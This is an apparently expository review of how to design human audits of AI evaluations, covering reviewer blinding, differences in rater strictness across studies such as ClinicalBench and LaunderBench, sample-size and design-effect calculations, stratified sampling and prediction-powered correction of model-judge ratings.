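Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, took more care over the mechanics. They asked six models to review 31 scientific papers, each with a known contradiction between a figure and the text. Two models, one of them also a reviewer, then judged whether each of the 1,445 reviews had found the contradiction. To check those judgments, two co-authors rated 100 reviews.

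Each author received a spreadsheet that omitted the reviewing model's name, the experimental condition and the graders' verdict. The sample contained several groups, including 20 reviews that the graders had accepted and 30 that they thought had criticised the wrong thing. In the original order, an author could have noticed that the first 20 reviews were all good and expected the next one to be good too. Each spreadsheet therefore had its own random order, with new identifiers that did not reveal the groups.

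A hidden key recorded each review's group and the group's size in the full collection so that the results could be weighted later. The scoring script produced no statistics until both spreadsheets were complete and contained only valid codes, so no one could check partial results and then change how they rated the rest. This check would not have caught the MexRegQA problem, though, because a skipped item stored as a valid rating looks complete.

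The two authors agreed closely on whether a review had found the known contradiction, with a kappa of 0.898. Of the 19 accepted reviews that they could decide, both confirmed only 10. They had built the grading procedure and still found it too lenient, which suggests that the blinding worked reasonably well. Because of this result, they treat the graders' acceptance rates as useful for comparing conditions, but not as the true share of contradictions found.

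Deleting labels can't remove clues from the text itself. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the models which figure to look at in one condition and gave no hint in another. The reviews raised a concern about that figure 82% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. A reader who saw equal numbers of reviews from each condition and guessed "hint" whenever a review raised such a concern would be right about 81% of the time (calculated from the published rates). The audit covered only the earlier reviews, so it avoided this problem, but no person checked the later ones.

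Citations contain similar clues, such as a model's tendency to quote whole paragraphs. Organisers can make the formatting uniform, but they can't rewrite the steps without changing what they are testing. They can, however, ask reviewers at the end to guess which model wrote each item. If the guesses are much better than chance, the audit wasn't fully blind.

### Evidence from medicine

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect of blinding on a larger scale, using trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another didn't. The main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes required some judgement. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% (95% interval 4% to 57%). The size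 and direction of the difference between assessors varied greatly from trial to trial.

The two kinds of assessor could agree on nearly every patient and still produce this bias, because disagreement on a few patients was enough to cause it. The same arithmetic applies to citations. Suppose a blind reviewer finds 20 unsupported citations among 100 from each of two models. A second reviewer, who knows the models' names and prefers the first model, accepts three of its unsupported citations and rejects three supported ones from the other. The reviewers agree on 194 of 200 citations, or 97%, but the second counts 17 unsupported citations from the first model and 23 from the other. This moves the odds ratio from 1 to 0.69, although the models are equal.

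A smaller study, *Does blinding of readers affect the results of meta-analyses?* (Berlin, 1997), found almost no effect. It repeated five meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Some readers selected papers and extracted data without seeing identifying details such as the authors and journal, while others saw everything. The two groups disagreed about which papers to include, but their combined odds ratios were 0.63 and 0.64.

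Rating a citation resembles both tasks. Reviewers have the text in front of them, as Berlin's readers did, and knowing who wrote a step such as "Fleming was born in August 1881" probably has little effect on their rating. But "supported" can also depend on how much paraphrase or inference a reviewer allows, and a preference can influence that judgment, as it can when a doctor assesses whether a patient has improved. Knowing the model would therefore probably do the most harm on borderline items, which also decide close comparisons.

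Neither medical study tested what happens when a reviewer sees another rater's verdict on the same item. The case for hiding verdicts is still strong because doing so has almost no drawbacks. Hiding context can keep a reviewer from answering, as it did for the physician who saw only part of a note and couldn't answer two of the questions.

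## ClinicalBench and LaunderBench: who the reviewers are

Reviewers can judge the same blinded packet by different standards. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) reports an audit in which one external physician found a large improvement in a medical question-answering system and another found almost none. In the *LaunderBench* audit of how confidently models state badly sourced claims, however, the majority verdict of five volunteers matched a model judge's verdict on every answer. The two groups of reviewers were very different and had to answer very different questions.

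### Three physicians and the same 100 answers

Stinard, an emergency physician, built a system that answers questions about hospital patients. It extracts facts from their notes, records whether each one is current, past, denied or about a relative, and passes the relevant facts to a language model. The baseline is the same model without the patient's record. Three physicians, including Stinard, rated both answers to each of 50 questions as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Random A and B labels hid which system wrote each answer.

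| | Author | Senior external physician | External resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Over 20 years | Over 20 years | Still in training |
| Relation to the study | Built the system | External | External, no earlier relationship with the author |
| Correct / partially correct / incorrect | 46 / 22 / 32 | 39 / 29 / 32 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Baseline answers rated correct | 28% | 24% | 64% |
| New system's answers rated correct | 64% | 54% | 66% |
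| Gain | 36 points (p = 0.00028) | 30 points (p = 0.00073) | 2 points (p = 1.0) |

The counts of incorrect answers are calculated from the other two. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where one system's answer was rated correct and the other's wasn't. It tests whether one system was rated correct on more of those questions than expected by chance.

A majority vote of the three reviewers gives a gain of 24 points (p = 0.0075), but that figure alone does not show that one of them found practically no gain.

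The gain shrinks with the reviewer's distance from the author, from 36 points to 30 to 2. Goodwill towards the system could explain this, but so could the resident's lesser experience and more lenient standard, and three reviewers are too few to separate these explanations.

### Why more items wouldn't help

The published figures are enough to reconstruct how the two external physicians' ratings overlapped:

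| | Resident: correct | Resident: not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Senior: correct | 35 | 4 |
| Senior: not fully correct | 30 | 31 |

The two physicians agreed on 66 of 100 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36. In 30 of the 34 disagreements, only the resident accepted the answer. If the two had been equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 audits. Rating 1,000 answers instead of 100 would measure each physician's gain more precisely, but the resident would still accept about 65% of answers and the other physician about 39%.

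With those acceptance rates, the two had to disagree on at least 26 answers, so their kappa could not have exceeded 0.51. Kappa was higher, 0.43 to 0.49, for the pairs that included the author. Stinard considers this consistent with the author having influenced the other two. Another possible explanation is that the author accepted 46 answers, which is between the other two totals, and so would tend to agree with each of them more than they agreed with each other.

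Stinard attributes the small gain in the resident's ratings to her limited use of the "partially correct" label. The resident applied it to only 10 answers and usually called borderline answers correct. The three physicians rejected similar numbers of answers outright, so they differed mainly over which answers were good enough to call correct. When Stinard counts partially correct answers as correct, the gain in the majority rating falls to 12 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.18). Much of the new system's advantage therefore depended on the distinction between partially correct and correct answers, which the resident seldom made. A practice round might have revealed this, but Stinard replaced the planned 10-item round with written instructions.

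Exam boards have the same problem with people who mark essays. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard model for it, the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{threshold}_k$$

In an audit, $P(k)$ is the probability that a reviewer gives an answer the rating $k$, and $P(k-1)$ is the probability of the next rating down. The right side contains the quality of the system, the difficulty of the question, the severity of the reviewer and the threshold for reaching rating $k$. Fitting the model separates a system's quality from the severity of its reviewers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose applying this family of models to human ratings of AI output. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted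 such models to hate-speech ratings by nine language models and found that the language models differed systematically from people in severity.

The basic model assumes that a reviewer is equally severe towards every system, which doesn't fit the resident well. The senior physician accepted 12 of the baseline's 50 answers and 27 of the new system's, so the odds of acceptance rose by a factor of 3.7. The resident accepted 32 of the baseline's answers. If she had differed from the senior physician only by a constant severity, her odds would have risen by the same factor and she would have accepted about 87% of the new system's answers, but she accepted 66%. With 50 questions, chance could account for some of that gap.

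Alternatively, the resident may have been lenient towards refusals, which the baseline gave more often. Without the patient's record, it often replied that it had too little information. When Stinard changed an automatic scorer to mark such replies incorrect, the baseline's score on the full 400 questions fell from about 50% to 21.8%. The published protocol doesn't make clear whether a sensible refusal counts as "correct". If the resident gave credit for refusals and the senior physicians didn't, adding a sentence to the instructions would help more than any statistical correction.

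Differences in strictness between reviewers usually matter less than they did here. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no ratings in which 186 physicians judged whether models' answers to health questions met a written criterion. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in ratings. This works out to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often different physicians said yes, so a 26-point gap between two of them would be unusual. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

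Most of the variance in HealthBench, 81.8%, was specific to individual cases. Disagreement was about twice as common when information was missing or the question was ambiguous (28.0%) as when physicians had found no uncertainty in the question (13.2%). With genuine medical uncertainty alone, the rate was 13.4%. Better items would therefore probably reduce disagreement more than stricter selection of reviewers. But in ClinicalBench, one unusually lenient physician had a third of the votes, whereas such a reviewer would hardly affect HealthBench's pool of 186.

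### Leaving the author out

Stinard's main result excludes the author's ratings and counts an answer as correct only if both external physicians rated it correct. By that rule, the baseline got 12 of 50 questions right and the new system got 23, a gain of 22 percentage points (95% interval 5.1 to 31.5). Only the new system was right on 15 questions, and only the baseline was right on four (p = 0.0192).

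Excluding the author removes a conflict of interest, since Stinard also founded a company that is exploring uses of the technology. But two reviewers can tie, so the analysis needs a rule for disagreements, and the choice strongly affects the result. Nearly all the disputed answers were ones that only the resident accepted, so requiring both votes gives the senior physician's verdict on 96 of the 100 answers. Requiring only one vote gives the resident's verdict on 96, and the gain falls to 10 points. The average of the two physicians' separate gains is 16 points. Stinard publishes the separate results and both rules, so readers can compare them.

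Stinard made this the main analysis after the ratings were complete, in response to outside criticism that the author's several roles threatened the original main analysis. The ratings did not change, and the new main analysis already existed as a secondary check. Stinard discloses all of this, but the rule would be more convincing if the choice had come before the results.

It is also unclear how independent the external physicians were. Stinard calls both of them independent in one place, but elsewhere describes the resident as the only reviewer with no earlier relationship to the author. The other external physician, whose verdicts the 22-point gain follows, apparently did have one. Those verdicts may still be correct, but leaving out the author's ratings is a weaker safeguard than it first appears.

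### What the physicians found in the reference answers

The physicians also rated the benchmark's reference answers. Stinard had found 56% of them less than fully correct in a larger internal audit, and reports that the external physicians found defects in 61–64%. Software had written most of these answers from the hospital notes and often misread them. For example, it treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, when doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic one. An automatic scorer that relied on these references agreed with Stinard's ratings only 54% of the time.

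External confirmation is valuable, but similar defect rates don't show that the physicians objected to the same answers. Two people who reject 61 and 64 of the same 100 answers could have as few as 25 rejections in common. Stinard reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.615 for the correctness of the references, but also writes that the study did not formally measure agreement on them. The resident's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since she called 31 references fully correct, which would make 69% defective by the internal audit's definition.

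One of the three reviewers was the strictest about reference answers and the most lenient about models' answers. A reviewer's strictness on one question doesn't reliably predict their strictness on another, even within the same packet.

### LaunderBench: one coarse question

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice when several web pages repeat one weak source. In one scenario, four pages give the melting point of an invented alloy as 924 °C, and all four cite a blog post in which a hobbyist gives the figure as a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established. A model judge decides whether each answer presents the claim as established, hedges, traces the claim to a weak source or doesn't commit. The main measure is how often a model calls a weakly sourced claim established.

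To check the judge, five volunteers each rated 112 answers. The organisers hid the model, the test condition and the judge's label. The volunteers also didn't see the web pages, so they could rate only how strongly each answer asserted the claim, not whether a source supported it. Their form had an extra label, "debunked", for answers that gave evidence against the claim, and a fixed order for choosing between labels. They first practised on examples with feedback, then spent a median of about 2.7 hours on the packet, or roughly a minute and a half per answer.

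| Comparison | Kappa, established or not | Kappa, all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority and the usual judge (72 answers) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Human majority and a stronger judge, GPT-5.5 (112 answers) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The five volunteers with one another (112 answers) | Not reported | 0.64 |

The human majority and the judges disagreed only about which of the other labels to give answers that did not present the claim as established. Most often, the human majority chose "debunked" and the judge chose the weak-source label. The judge's standard instructions don't include "debunked", so some of these mismatches may come from the difference between those instructions and the reviewers' form.

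As in SimInter, merging labels raised agreement because it removed the boundaries people disagreed about. The ClinicalBench comparison also used two categories, but it kept "correct" separate from "partially correct", the distinction the physicians disagreed about. LaunderBench's ratings are reliable for how often a model calls something established, but less so for whether it hedged or traced the source.

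The sample also made the coarse question easier. All the answers came from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus, which in the main test had called 96% and 0% of the weakly sourced claims established. Models between those extremes may write more ambiguous answers. For one of them, Qwen3-30B, the usual judge counted 53 of 100 claims as established, but two stronger judges counted 64 to 67. The volunteers rated none of its answers, so their perfect agreement with the judge doesn't show which count is right. Even for the models they rated, 72 matches out of 72 are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 95%.

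### Dropping one volunteer at a time

One of the five volunteers had designed the study and knew its hypothesis. Jiao and colleagues recalculated the binary result without that person, and then without each of the others, and kappa was 1.00 every time.

Removing one of five votes can turn a 3–2 majority into a tie but can't reverse it, and the comparison excludes tied answers. The full majority matched the judge on every answer, so the remaining majorities had to match too.

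The number of ties is much better evidence of agreement than the unchanged kappa. Excluding any one volunteer removed at most one tied answer from the comparison, and excluding the study's designer removed exactly one. If two answers had split 3–2, at least one volunteer would have been in the majority on both, and excluding that person would have produced two ties. So only one of the 112 answers can have split 3–2, and at least four of the five volunteers agreed on each of the others.

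Jiao and colleagues separately checked the ratings of the two volunteers who had no earlier involvement in the project. The two agreed with each other on 110 of the 112 answers, and on those they matched both judges wherever a comparison was possible. This check could have failed, because the two could have agreed with each other and still been outvoted by the other three. Four of the five volunteers didn't know the hypothesis, but two of those four had some earlier connection with the project. All five were unpaid colleagues, though none had a reporting relationship with the study's designer.

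The answer labels are useful only if the scenarios are sound. If a scenario accidentally contained independent evidence, "established" might be the right answer, but the benchmark would count it as a failure. Four reviewers, again including the designer, therefore checked 40 scenarios in a separate audit without seeing the intended answers. They judged whether all the pages in a scenario led back to one source, whether that source was weak, and whether the scenario contained any independent support.

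A majority of reviewers passed 39 of the 40 scenarios and correctly identified the original source in all 40. The reviewers were unanimous on whether there was a single weak source, but they were unanimous on independent support in only 30 scenarios. One reviewer dissented in nine of the other ten, and the reviewers split 2–2 in the tenth. Removing all ten changed no model's rate by more than 2.2 points.

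The three reviewers who didn't know the hypothesis passed all 40 scenarios by majority. The designer, who had the most reason to defend the benchmark, must therefore have been one of the two who voted against the split scenario. Readers can work this out only because Jiao and colleagues published the results with and without the designer's votes.

### What to publish about each reviewer

An audit report should describe each reviewer's experience with the subject and any practice they had with the instructions, because "external physician" or "volunteer" is not enough detail. It should also disclose whether each reviewer is an author, has worked with the authors before or was paid, and any financial interests they have.

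An audit should record separately whether reviewers know the hypothesis and whether they are familiar with the systems. Stinard acknowledges that the new system's answers can be more structured than the baseline's, so the person who built it might recognise them despite the random labels.

Alongside the pooled result, the report should give each reviewer's count of every label, the main result calculated from that reviewer's ratings alone, and their agreement with each of the other reviewers. Stinard publishes nearly all of this, so readers can see what went wrong. Jiao and colleagues give only a range for pairwise agreement between volunteers, from 0.54 to 0.79 on the full set of labels, so readers can't tell whether one person accounts for the low end.

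Individual results are comparable only if the reviewers rated the same items or random shares of them. Otherwise a reviewer who happened to receive worse citations would look strict. Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient during a long session, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns. Repeating a few early items near the end would help detect this.

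## Audits of cited reports: how many claims and how many reviewers

Reviewers' time is usually the largest cost of an audit, and how long they take depends heavily on how much text they have to read for each claim. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, timed three reviewers as they checked claims from three systems that summarise groups of news articles. One system cites whole passages and another cites short spans. The third, Guan's own, breaks the articles into single claims, each tied to a short quote, then writes the summary from those claims.

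### Shorter citations are faster to check

Each reviewer rated 255 claims from each system as fully supported, partially supported or not supported:

| What the system cites | Cited tokens per claim | Mean time per rating | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 95 | 31 seconds | 68% |
| Short spans | 34 | 14 seconds | 82% |
| Short spans tied to single claims | 22 | 9 seconds | 89% |

Reviewers spent 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per cited token (a word or part of a word) with all three systems, as calculated from the table, so most of the time saved probably comes from having less to read. The support rates are harder to interpret because each system also wrote its own claims.

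Fleiss' kappa for the three labels was 0.68. Guan hid the systems' names and gave every item the same fonts and layout, although reviewers could see that some citations were much longer than others. The items came in sets of three, one from each system, and a Latin square varied the order within each set so that every system came first, second and third equally often across the three reviewers. Otherwise, the system that usually came last could have looked faster to check only because the reviewers had warmed up. The reviewers earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to rush.

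The timings imply about 11.5 hours of rating in total (255 claims × 54 seconds × 3 reviewers). But each reviewer worked for about six hours, or 18 hours for all three, including time to read the instructions and complete a 20-item practice round. A time estimate based only on seconds per claim would have been more than a third too low.

Reviewers saw only the claim and the cited text, and couldn't open the rest of the article. They had no "cannot tell" option and were told to choose "not supported" if the text wasn't enough. Both choices save time, but a reviewer who sees only "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1929" can't know that the preceding words were "Some older books wrongly state that". An audit using this format could show the surrounding text for a small random sample of items to measure how often it changes the rating.

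### How many claims to rate

If $p$ is the true share of supported claims and $d$ is the margin of error the auditors can accept, the number of independent claims they need for a 95% interval is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The required sample is largest when the share of supported claims, $p$, is 0.5. A margin of ±5 percentage points then takes 385 claims. If the auditors are confident that about 90% of claims are supported, 139 are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims. Comparing two systems takes more claims because both rates are uncertain. Estimating the difference to within ±5 points takes up to 769 claims from each system.

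This formula assumes that the claims are independent, which steps from the same answer rarely are. A model that misreads a question may choose bad citations throughout its answer. If auditors rate $m$ steps from each answer, they need to multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the steps in an answer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than steps from different answers, and 1 if the steps in each answer are either all supported or all unsupported. With five steps per answer and $\rho$ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the sample grows from 385 steps to 847, drawn from about 170 answers. The 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot can provide a better estimate.

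The table shows both sample sizes as hours of work for two reviewers who each rate every item. The last two rows use the times from Rashkin and colleagues' trained reviewers and the faster end of Jacovi and colleagues' range for REVEAL.

| Time per rating | 385 independent claims | 847 clustered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 14 seconds | 3.0 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 31 seconds | 6.6 hours | 14.6 hours |
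| 73 seconds (answers in conversation) | 15.6 hours | 34 hours |
| 5 minutes (REVEAL steps) | 64 hours | 141 hours |

These figures exclude training, breaks and adjudication.

Rating several steps per answer can still be worthwhile, because the reviewer has to read the question and the answer only once. If that reading takes time $a$ and each rating takes time $b$, the most efficient number of steps per answer is

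$$m = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With two minutes of reading, 14 seconds per step and $\rho$ = 0.3, this gives 4.5 steps per answer. Beyond that, reviewers get more information per hour by moving on to another answer.

Clustering could also change how to read Guan's results. The two systems that cite short spans differ by seven points in full support. If all the claims are independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about 1 to 13 points. A design effect of just over 1.3 would widen the interval to include zero. Clustering is much less likely to account for the 21-point gap between Guan's system and the one that cites passages.

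### 8,800 ratings from 20 research sessions

The problem is much worse when each answer contributes hundreds of items. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) built an automatic evaluator for agents that plan, search the web and write a report in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. Two reviewers tested the parts that existing benchmarks couldn't test by checking 20 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's session. Each trajectory contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, or roughly 8,800 units across all 20. At 10 to 20 seconds per unit, one pass took 25–50 hours.

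The reviewers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. But 8,800 units from 20 trajectories contain far less information than 8,800 independent units. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the design effect would be 133, and the audit would be equivalent to about 66 independent units, enough for a margin of error of ±12 points. With the same $\rho$, rating 20 units from each of 100 trajectories would be equivalent to about 300 independent units and take less than a quarter as many ratings. If $\rho$ were only 0.05, the original audit would be equivalent to about 380 independent units, which is respectable but still small for the amount of work.

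Rating more units per trajectory can't solve this. With $\rho$ = 0.3, a margin of ±5 points requires at least 116 trajectories, even if reviewers rate every unit in each one.

Reading whole trajectories also let the reviewers trace later actions back to earlier false claims. Zhan and colleagues used the settled labels to improve the evaluator's prompts, and repeated the procedure three times. The share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to about 4%. If all three rounds used the same 20 trajectories, as the description suggests, the 4% measures how well the evaluator handles the cases its developers used to tune it. A fresh set of trajectories could easily produce more errors.

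The 4% is also hard to reconcile with the evaluator's final rating of "clean", which allows at most five minor discrepancies per trajectory. Four percent of 441 units is about 18, so either the last round covered far fewer units or the rating didn't follow the published scale.

### More claims or more reviewers

Increasing the number of claims reduces only some of the uncertainty. When $k$ reviewers all rate the same $n$ claims, the variance of the measured support rate is approximately

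$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{claim}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reviewer}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nk}$$

The first term comes from differences between claims. The second comes from differences in how strict reviewers are, and only adding reviewers can reduce it. The third comes from everything else, including accidental mistakes.

Differences in strictness between reviewers can be the largest source of error. Suppose strictness varies with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, as it did among the physicians in HealthBench. If two reviewers each rate all 385 claims, the margin of error is about ±10 points, compared with ±5 if reviewers were equally strict. If five reviewers each rate a different fifth of the claims, the margin is about ±8, with half as many ratings. However, the two-reviewer design can measure agreement, because both reviewers rate the same claims.

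When the same reviewers rate two systems, any strictness they apply equally to both cancels out of the comparison. But a reviewer may be more lenient towards one system than the other, and rating more claims won't average out that difference. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated the size of this effect from 350,000 scores by nine model judges. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems. On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, two judges scoring 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, as did one judge scoring 77. One judge could not have reached 0.80 with any number of items.

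Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand replaced a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, one judge was enough, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. These judges were models rating general quality, so the specific numbers don't carry over to people rating citations, though the algebra does.

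Other recent studies disagree about whether to use a fixed budget for more items or for more ratings per item, largely because they have different goals. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports simulations using conversations whose emotions had been labelled by several people. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading the labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant at 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions of the other labels only about a third as much as the first.

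The results in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favour collecting more responses per item. The study used ratings of toxicity and chatbot safety, on which people often have lasting disagreements, to examine what it takes to establish a significant difference between systems. Allowing for differences between raters increased both the p-values and the required budgets. The recommendation applies particularly to measures that compare the whole spread of opinions. An auditor who only wants an average support rate has less reason to collect many opinions about each claim.

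Adding reviewers does not always improve agreement. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated image labelling and found that agreement rose steeply with the first few raters and levelled off after about six to eight. If the raters belonged to two similarly sized groups with different conventions, agreement stayed low even with more raters. A citation audit would have the same problem if one group of reviewers accepted paraphrases and another didn't, and clarifying the rule would cost less than adding reviewers.

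Adding raters can make results worse when the total number of ratings is fixed and small. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found this effect with model judges. Each judge contributed too few comparisons for the method to estimate how that judge rates. With plenty of comparisons, adding judges improved the ranking.

For most citation audits, it therefore makes sense to spread the claims across several reviewers and have two people rate only some of them.

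### When one person checks each item

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that an agent answers by following citations between scientific papers. Seven auditors divided up 1,078 questions, so each question was rated only once. They checked whether the question was clear, whether the papers supported the reference answer, and whether the labels for the relevant sections were right. The auditors had a model-written guide to the evidence, so their judgements were not blind.

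The median check took 88 seconds and the mean was 97, excluding reviews longer than five minutes as likely breaks. At that mean, checking everything once takes about 29 hours, and a second check would double that. Park and colleagues chose full coverage over agreement statistics and list this as a limitation. The choice was reasonable for cleaning a dataset, because every bad question an auditor finds can be removed.

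The auditors flagged 116 questions, and the lead author reviewed them, removing 35 and keeping 81. Nobody systematically reviewed the 962 questions that had passed, so the lead author's review could correct overly strict auditors but not overly lenient ones. The auditors' median times ranged from 56 to 211 seconds, but because no items overlapped, the data cannot show whether the faster auditors missed more.

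A second auditor could have rated 200 random questions in about 5.4 hours. But at the rate in this audit, the first auditor would have flagged only about 22 of the 200, and about six would have been among those the lead author removed. If the second auditor had confirmed 11 of the 22 flags, the 95% interval for that 50% would have run from 31% to 69%. The audit would have measured overall agreement precisely but agreement on bad questions only very roughly.

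### Sampling by group and weighting the results

It would be better to give all 116 flagged questions a second rating, along with a random 200 of the 962 that passed. This would take about 8.5 hours. The second auditors should receive all 316 questions in one shuffled packet and not know which were flagged.

Each of the 200 passed questions in the packet represents 4.81 of the 962 questions that the first auditors passed. If the second auditors flagged six of the 200, the estimate for all 962 would be about 29. The same weights apply to the agreement figure. If the second auditors also confirmed 58 of the 116 flags, raw agreement in the packet would be 80%, but the weighted estimate for all 1,078 questions would be 92%. The raw figure is lower because the packet is enriched with flagged questions.

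This is *stratified sampling*: auditors divide the population into groups, or strata, sample each one separately, and weight the results by the size of each group. For a support rate, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of all claims in group $h$ and $\hat p_h$ is the support rate that reviewers found there.

A model judge's verdict is a convenient way to form the groups. Suppose a judge accepts 8,000 of 10,000 citations and rejects 2,000. Reviewers rate 200 from each group and find that 90% of the accepted citations and 30% of the rejected ones are supported. The raw average is 60%, but weighting each group by its share of all citations gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%.

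The equal split estimates the overall rate with a margin of ±3.6 points, compared with ±4.1 for a simple random sample of 400. Choosing 320 accepted citations and 80 rejected ones, in proportion to their shares, would lower the margin to ±3.3. But the equal split gives reviewers 200 rejected citations to examine instead of 80, so it better suits auditors who mainly want to know how often the judge rejects good citations.

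### Adding a model judge's ratings

The judge has rated all 10,000 citations, and auditors can also use those ratings directly. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, starts with the judge's average on the full set and uses a small human sample to correct it. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for applying the method to AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the estimate is

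$$\hat p = \bar f_N + (\bar Y_n - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar f_N$ is the share of all $N$ citations that the judge accepts. In the random sample of $n$ citations that people also rated, $\bar Y_n$ is the share they rated as supported and $\bar f_n$ is the share the judge accepts.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the 10,000. In a random sample of 400, people accept 304 (76%) and the judge accepts 312 (78%). The judge's acceptance rate is therefore two points too high, and the corrected estimate for the full set is 78%. This is higher than the human figure because the judge accepted a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more bad citations.

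The gain depends on how often the judge and the reviewers agree on individual citations, because the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

If they disagree on 56 of the 400, the result is as precise as one from about 500 human ratings alone. That figure of 500 is called the *effective sample size*. If they disagree on only 20, it rises to about 1,300.

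A poor judge can make this simple version worse than using no judge. In the audit by Hwang and colleagues, the judge and the experts agreed on full support for 69% of claims. Given that disagreement and the judge's strong leniency, the variance of $Y-f$ is about 0.26. This is above 0.25, the maximum variance of a yes-or-no human rating, so the simple correction would always lose precision. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number, $\lambda$, chosen from the data. It ranges from near 1 for a useful judge to near 0 for a useless one, in which case the human average is almost unchanged.

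The method works even if the judge is biased, provided the human sample represents the full set. If the sample is stratified, auditors can apply the correction within each group. If several steps come from one answer, they should analyse per-answer averages. They also need to fix the sample size in advance, because the usual interval assumes they have done so.

Any error that people and the judge share remains in the estimate, since the human ratings serve as the standard.

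### What a perfect score rules out

Small samples can look especially convincing when reviewers find no errors. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) used a model to extract nearly 5.5 million facts about plants and animals, such as size and toxicity, usually with a supporting quote. Wang personally checked 50 toxicity records and accepted them all. In another sample, he checked whether 100 quotes supported the extracted values, and all of them did.

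The 95% Wilson intervals have lower limits of 92.9% and 96.3%. If only 93% of toxicity records were acceptable, a sample of 50 would still contain no unacceptable ones about 3% of the time. Raising the lower limit to 99% would require a sample of 381 records, all of them acceptable.

The 100 records came from about 5.06 million outside the safety-critical categories. If the sample is representative, a failure rate of 3.7% is still possible, which would mean about 187,000 records with inadequate quotes. Half of the sample had the model's "high" confidence label and half had "medium", so the result for each label is 50 out of 50, with a lower limit of 92.9%.

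The toxicity sample covered two of the four kinds of safety-critical record. Those two account for only 4.5% of such records (calculated from the published counts).

The intervals also account only for sampling error. Wang built the system, rated the records without blinding and had no second reviewer. He acknowledges these limits, calls the audits preliminary and has published both samples so that others can rate them. A few hours of independent rating would be more informative than another 100 records rated by Wang.

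### Removing a system that confuses reviewers

Disagreement among reviewers can also tempt auditors to remove the disputed items. In the follow-up audit by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers rated 80 claims from research reports against excerpts from the cited sources. They could skip claims outside their expertise, but the instructions discouraged this because skipping hard claims would make the sample easier.

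The 69% agreement between the researcher and the model judge on full support has a 95% interval of about 58% to 78%, if the claims are independent. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated a claim fully supported and the researcher didn't. That split is much too lopsided to be chance, even in a sample this small, so the audit gives stronger evidence that the judge is lenient than it gives for the exact rate of agreement.

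The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Excluding Elicit's claims raised agreement on full support from 69% to 75%, and agreement on whether individual citations supported their claims from 75% to 81%. If Elicit had supplied a sixth of the 80 claims, agreement on full support for its claims would have been below 40%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. That is plausible, but the judge still called some of those claims fully supported when the researchers did not.

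The 75% figure therefore measures only how well the judge works on systems whose claims people can understand. It helps locate the source of the problem, but someone choosing a judge for all of these systems needs the 69% figure, because the judge will have to rate the confusing claims too.

Removing Elicit also changes the comparison between systems. In a separate part of the study, experts ranked whole reports from six systems and put Elicit fifth, while the benchmark put it second. The two rankings order four of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those four pairs include Elicit. Without Elicit, the published correlation between the benchmark's scores and the experts' preferences rises from 0.40 to 0.70, but the higher figure excludes the benchmark's largest error.

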